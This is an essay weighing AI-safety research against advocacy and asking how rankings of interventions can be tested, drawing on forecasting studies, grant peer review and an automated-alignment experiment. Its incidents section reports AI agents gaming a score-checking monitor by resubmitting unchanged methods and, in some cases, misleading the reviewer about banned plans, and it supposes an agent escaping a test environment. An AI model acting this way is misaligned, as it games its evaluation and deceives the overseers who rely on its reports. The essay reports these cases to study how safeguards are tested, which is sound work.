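Much of the disagreement over whether to fund research or advocacy is about what is holding safety back. Suppose a technique reduces risk only if researchers find it and a company or government then adopts it. In an invented case, the chance of finding it is 20%, the chance of adoption once it is found is 10%, and the technique would remove two percentage points of risk. The expected reduction is 20% × 10% × 2, or 0.04 points. Raising the chance of discovery by ten percentage points adds 0.02, while raising the chance of adoption by ten adds 0.04. If both are equally easy to raise, money should go to whichever is less likely.

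A fair argument for funding research is that many techniques are missing. Some of Uuk and colleagues' respondents noted that auditors lack standard ways to test for many risks. A law requiring audits will achieve little if nobody knows what to look for. But several other popular measures, such as whistleblower protections and incident reporting, need hardly any new research.

Dickens agrees that alignment is nowhere near solved but draws the opposite conclusion. If the technical problem is that hard, research is unlikely to solve it in time, whereas it is less clear what good regulation would take. This is only partly convincing, because uncertainty about how hard regulation would be leaves more room for success but doesn't make success likely. Dickens's more convincing argument is that policymakers already have some idea of how to regulate AI and few people are working to get rules passed.

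O'Brien and colleagues describe companies investing billions of dollars to reach human-level AI, so even $500 million for safety research would be modest by comparison. Jones compares the risk from AI to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At today's GDP, 4% is more than $1 trillion, over 10,000 times estimated worldwide safety spending in 2024.

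However, the United States gave up that 4% by reducing economic activity. The closest equivalent for AI is slower development, so the comparison supports delay at least as well as it supports research funding. And if research is underfunded relative to capabilities, advocacy is even more underfunded.

A newer argument for research is that AI systems could do much of it, so each dollar would buy more. If automation halved the cost of the broad programme in the example to $5 million, the chance of success it needs would fall from 35% to 18%. One objection is that the same tools would speed up work on capabilities. Falling costs may also be a reason to delay funding research. If a dollar will buy twice as much research in two years, a funder could spend now on things that automation won't make cheaper, such as building trust with legislators. This wouldn't apply to research that people need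 before they can rely on automated researchers, such as ways to check their work.

The case for advocacy depends heavily on how soon transformative AI arrives. Dickens argues that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and that spending 10 to 20 years building a consensus on policy would be ideal but probably too slow. This timing argument is a strong objection to slow theoretical work but a weaker one to evaluations, because when O'Brien and colleagues asked about progress within two years, respondents rated several kinds of evaluation above 4 out of 5.

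Researchers may also struggle to use more money effectively. O'Brien and colleagues report a shortage of researchers with the right skills, and identify eight important areas in which $10 million over two years would not achieve much. They suggest remedies such as training programmes and subsidised access to the most advanced models, but these would also need funding and time. Advocates face a similar limit, since few teams can turn a technical proposal into enforceable rules. Dickens thinks advocacy takes less skill than many people suppose, but that view is based on evidence about public protests, and politicians may be harder to impress.

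Safety research can backfire by making AI more reliable and therefore more profitable to develop. With a 50% chance of success, the broad programme in the example would remove 0.85 points of risk, but it would lose its lead over C if its side effects on capabilities added more than 0.25 points. Advocacy can backfire too. Dickens believes that telling people how important AI is has encouraged them to build it, and recommends talking about its dangers instead. Dickens admits that some respected colleagues think advocacy backfires by default, and doesn't know why they think so.

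Dickens's review is useful for its arguments, but it isn't a ranking of research against advocacy. Dickens spent three months on it, has no background in policy, and made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each. Dickens also chose not to investigate alignment projects, so the review could have missed a very good one.

### Slowing development

Slowing AI down has drawbacks that research doesn't. Dickens takes two objections seriously: people would wait longer for benefits such as better medicine, and AI might prevent other existential risks. On the second, Dickens reports that specialists broadly think the existential risk from AI is 10 to 100 times all the other existential risks combined. On those figures, a delay that left humanity exposed to all the other risks would still break even if it cut the risk from AI by 1% to 10%. For people who think AI is less dangerous than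 that, the cut would have to be much larger. Waiting longer for better medicine matters most to people who care mainly about those alive today.

Political feasibility is harder to judge. AI regulation is unpopular in Congress and the Trump administration but popular with the public, and Dickens thinks the 2026 congressional elections may produce a more favourable Congress. The California legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Dickens infers from its passage that a win is not far off. California later enacted SB 53, a weaker law that does not slow development. National rules could also hold back careful companies while less careful foreign rivals continue. Dickens acknowledges this problem and prefers international cooperation, which is usually harder to achieve.

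A delay also has to lower the risk somehow. It could give governments time to build institutions, but many people want a delay mainly so that safety research can catch up. In the example, if a delay raised the chance that results arrive in time from 25% to 75%, the broad programme would need a 47% chance of success to beat C. Without the delay, it would not beat C even if it were certain to succeed. The delay would be worth far less if nobody had funded the research. Scoring the two separately gives each the value it would have without the other, and so underrates the combination.

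## Can a ranking be tested before a catastrophe happens?

Nobody can test a whole ranking directly, because that would mean measuring how much each intervention changed the probability of a catastrophe. Waiting provides little evidence. If one forecaster puts the annual risk at 1% and another at 2%, a year without a catastrophe is only slightly more likely on the first view (99% against 98%), so it would take nearly 300 such years to favour the first by 20 to 1. If a catastrophe did happen, nobody could rerun history without a particular treaty or audit to see what difference it had made.

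Parts of a ranking can be tested before a catastrophe, because some of the judgements behind it are about earlier events or about things researchers can measure on today's models.

### Forecasts with and without a policy

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. To estimate what a policy would achieve, a forecaster gives two of them:

estimated effect = probability of catastrophe without the policy − probability with it

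The Delphi study's two scenarios work this way, but with an unspecified bundle of measures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is a closer match. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

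The forecasters also considered two safeguards. One would keep advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). The other would make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts expected the two together to bring the risk back close to its baseline. This estimate is more useful than an agreement score because it is a change in probability, but ranking the two safeguards would also require a forecast for each one alone.

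Conditional forecasts can also make a helpful policy look harmful, because governments tend to act when things look dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe. A law would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% if AI is dangerous and from 2% to 1.5% if it is fairly safe. Governments would pass the law 80% of the time in the dangerous case and 20% in the safe one. An accurate forecaster would then give a 12.3% risk if the law passes and 5.6% if it doesn't, even though the law removes a quarter of the risk whether AI is dangerous or fairly safe. The usual remedy is to ask forecasters to assume that the decision depended on something unrelated to the risk, such as one legislator's illness.

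Even a well-worded pair of forecasts, one assuming the policy passes and the other assuming it doesn't, is hard to score because only one can ever be compared with what happened.

In its largest project on AI, the institute has mostly asked about other conditions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability of an AI-related one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

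Progress could be slow because the technology has reached its limits or because a treaty holds back companies that could go faster. Those two worlds may differ a great deal, so the eight-point gap isn't necessarily the benefit of slowing AI down.

The same survey's one policy question was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. These answers help estimate how likely such a restriction is, but not how much it would reduce the risk. They can at least be checked against events, though which events count depends on the question's wording. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

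### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for earlier events that would change people's minds about extinction. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on many subjects. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would shift that estimate substantially. The team turned these events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how far each answer would move their estimate of the chance of extinction.

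McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects their belief to change on learning the answer. The top question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.34% of the maximum. Questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

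This ranking compares questions, and using it to rank policies would be a mistake. A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13%, but an event can score low because forecasters think it would hardly matter or because they think it is very unlikely to happen. A treaty that would halve the risk but has a 1% chance of being signed would score low. The sample was also tiny, and the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, while the experts were more interested in alignment and advanced capabilities.

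When the trees' first questions resolve in 2030, the team can test whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they predicted. A forecaster who doesn't was probably wrong about the reasons for their own estimate, so any ranking built on those reasons deserves less trust.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to threats to humanity. The tournament asked 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

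| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Both also greatly overestimated progress in carbon capture and in hydrogen from renewable electricity, so they weren't underestimating technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

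A later forecast was wrong in the same direction. In late 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these figures in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model had reached 33%. The set had only 15 problems, though, so 33% meant five problems, and earlier models had together solved three.

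Forecasts for a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the prediction was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity test Cybench. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also found the combined 2025 forecast about right on benchmarks, but too high on how much the public would care about AI. Someone who overestimates public concern may also overestimate the chance that a law passes.

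The error over several years is more serious for a ranking, because a panel that expects AI to arrive later than it does will overrate slow research.

The 2022 tournament offers little support for giving more weight to forecasters with good records, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Averaging forecasts has better support, because the median of all the forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but it can't remove errors that everyone shares.

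### Do reviewers' scores predict results?

Research funders have ranked proposals for decades, so their records show how well experts can predict which proposals will succeed. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. In that analysis, proposals that scored one standard deviation worse led to 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents.

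Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, the range in which funders have to choose. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant with above-average citations was paired with one with below-average citations, the more cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Only grants scored in the top 2% were clearly more productive than the rest, and 17% of grants with a perfect score produced no citations.

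Reviewers may be better than this suggests. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that a test looks weaker when researchers study only the people who passed it. In a classic case, scores on an aptitude test for pilots correlated at 0.64 with success in training, but at only 0.18 among the best-scoring 13% of applicants. NIH staff also negotiate changes to projects after review, so the funded project may not be the one that reviewers scored. Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH centre that manages peer review, which gave them a reason to defend it, but the statistical point is correct.

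Their other objection, which matters more here, is that citations alone are not a valid measure of scientific impact, so a correlation with citations doesn't show that reviewers chose well. Using such studies to defend a citation-based ranking of AI interventions would be circular. If popular topics keep attracting citations, a ranking by past citations will predict future citations very well, even if none of the interventions lowers the risk. Using patents as the measure partly avoids this problem, but a patent doesn't show that any patient was cured.

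In AI safety, experts can probably remove poor proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that funders identify the best 20% and then choose among them by lottery or according to the funders' own priorities. A lottery among many near-tied proposals would also help a foundation learn what its money had changed. The winners and losers would be alike on average, so the foundation could compare their later results, provided that it measured something other than citations.

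### Ranking techniques by experiment

Technical methods are easier to test than policies, because researchers can apply each one to the same model and measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this on a large scale for ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks.

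For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They shared results and continued for up to 48 hours. Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks, and on each benchmark Chen and colleagues measured

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

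A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The team also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For each of the ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it.

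For comparison, 28 human safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The optimizer's curse also favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, while humans supplied about four ideas per failure. If all the methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of 150 would typically score about 2.6 standard errors too high, and the best of four about one. The results on the unseen benchmark are therefore better evidence that the methods work than the comparison with humans.

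For a single failure, this is the best kind of ranking in the field because it orders methods by their measured effect on the same model. Comparing scores across failures requires knowing how much each failure contributes to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one method closes 40% of the gap on a failure that accounts for a tenth of the risk, and another closes 20% of the gap on a failure that accounts for half of it. If half of each improvement carries over to real use, the first method removes 2% of the total risk and the second removes 5%.

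Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and they describe the benchmarks as only proxies for misbehaviour in actual use. An AI system could pass every test of deception and still cause a catastrophe through a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

This kind of evidence also favours problems that come with a benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If AI agents do this research, it could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident. A method without a benchmark score may therefore address a more important problem than one with an excellent score. Experiments of this type also cannot compare either method with a treaty.

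### What incidents can show

Incidents test safeguards under conditions that their designers didn't choose. Some agents cheated in the automated-researcher experiment, which left a small record of such incidents. A monitor checked each method's code before it ran, and a second check afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure.

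This record is informative because it includes the total of 1,601, and most incident reports give no such total. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment, and staff overlook the alert. Isolation and alert-handling have each failed once, but isolation may have held 999 times before, while this was the first real alert. The observed failure rates would then be 0.1% for isolation and 100% for alert-handling. The second rate is based on a single case, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 100%. One incident is therefore not enough to rank the two safeguards that failed, or any that it didn't test.

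An incident short of catastrophe can reveal a weakness that nobody knew about, which is often more useful than another opinion survey. Engineers should fix the weakness, but after that, more money for the same safeguard may achieve little. Attacks that a safeguard quietly stopped are seldom reported, so a ranking based on incidents will tend to underrate safeguards that work.

More evidence of this kind will probably come. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. If they are right, measures against those would be the first to build up a track record, whether or not they also reduce larger dangers.

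### What to publish with a ranking

The people who compile a ranking can make it much easier to check by publishing a few more facts about each entry.

| Published item | Example for third-party audits |
|---|---|
| Dated prediction | 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, auditors will have found serious flaws that developers missed in at least a fifth of audited models |
| How to settle it | A named outside judge decides from the audit reports which flaws are serious |
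| Inputs | 30% chance that a law passes; 5% of the risk removed if it does; cost of $20 million |
| Sources | The 30% is the median of 12 forecasts; the 5% comes from one paper, which three others repeat |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% to 20% of the risk removed; 65% chance that audits beat the next entry per dollar |

The prediction concerns an early step because people will be able to observe it. One standard measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

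A few predictions are not enough to test a ranking. If a compiler correctly predicts which of two projects will do better 65% of the time, it takes about 85 independent comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing this from guessing. Compilers therefore need to make predictions for entries near the bottom of the ranking as well as the top, and several teams may have to pool their results.

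The exact wording of the questions should be public too, because readers can't catch errors in how a question was framed or reported without seeing what respondents were asked. After the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel, a reader found such an error in one question, according to the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The institute corrected its report.

Compilers should also commit to all this before the results come in. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before training, and the system locked the text against later changes. A compiler can do much the same by dating each version of a ranking and keeping the old ones online, including the entries that later versions drop.
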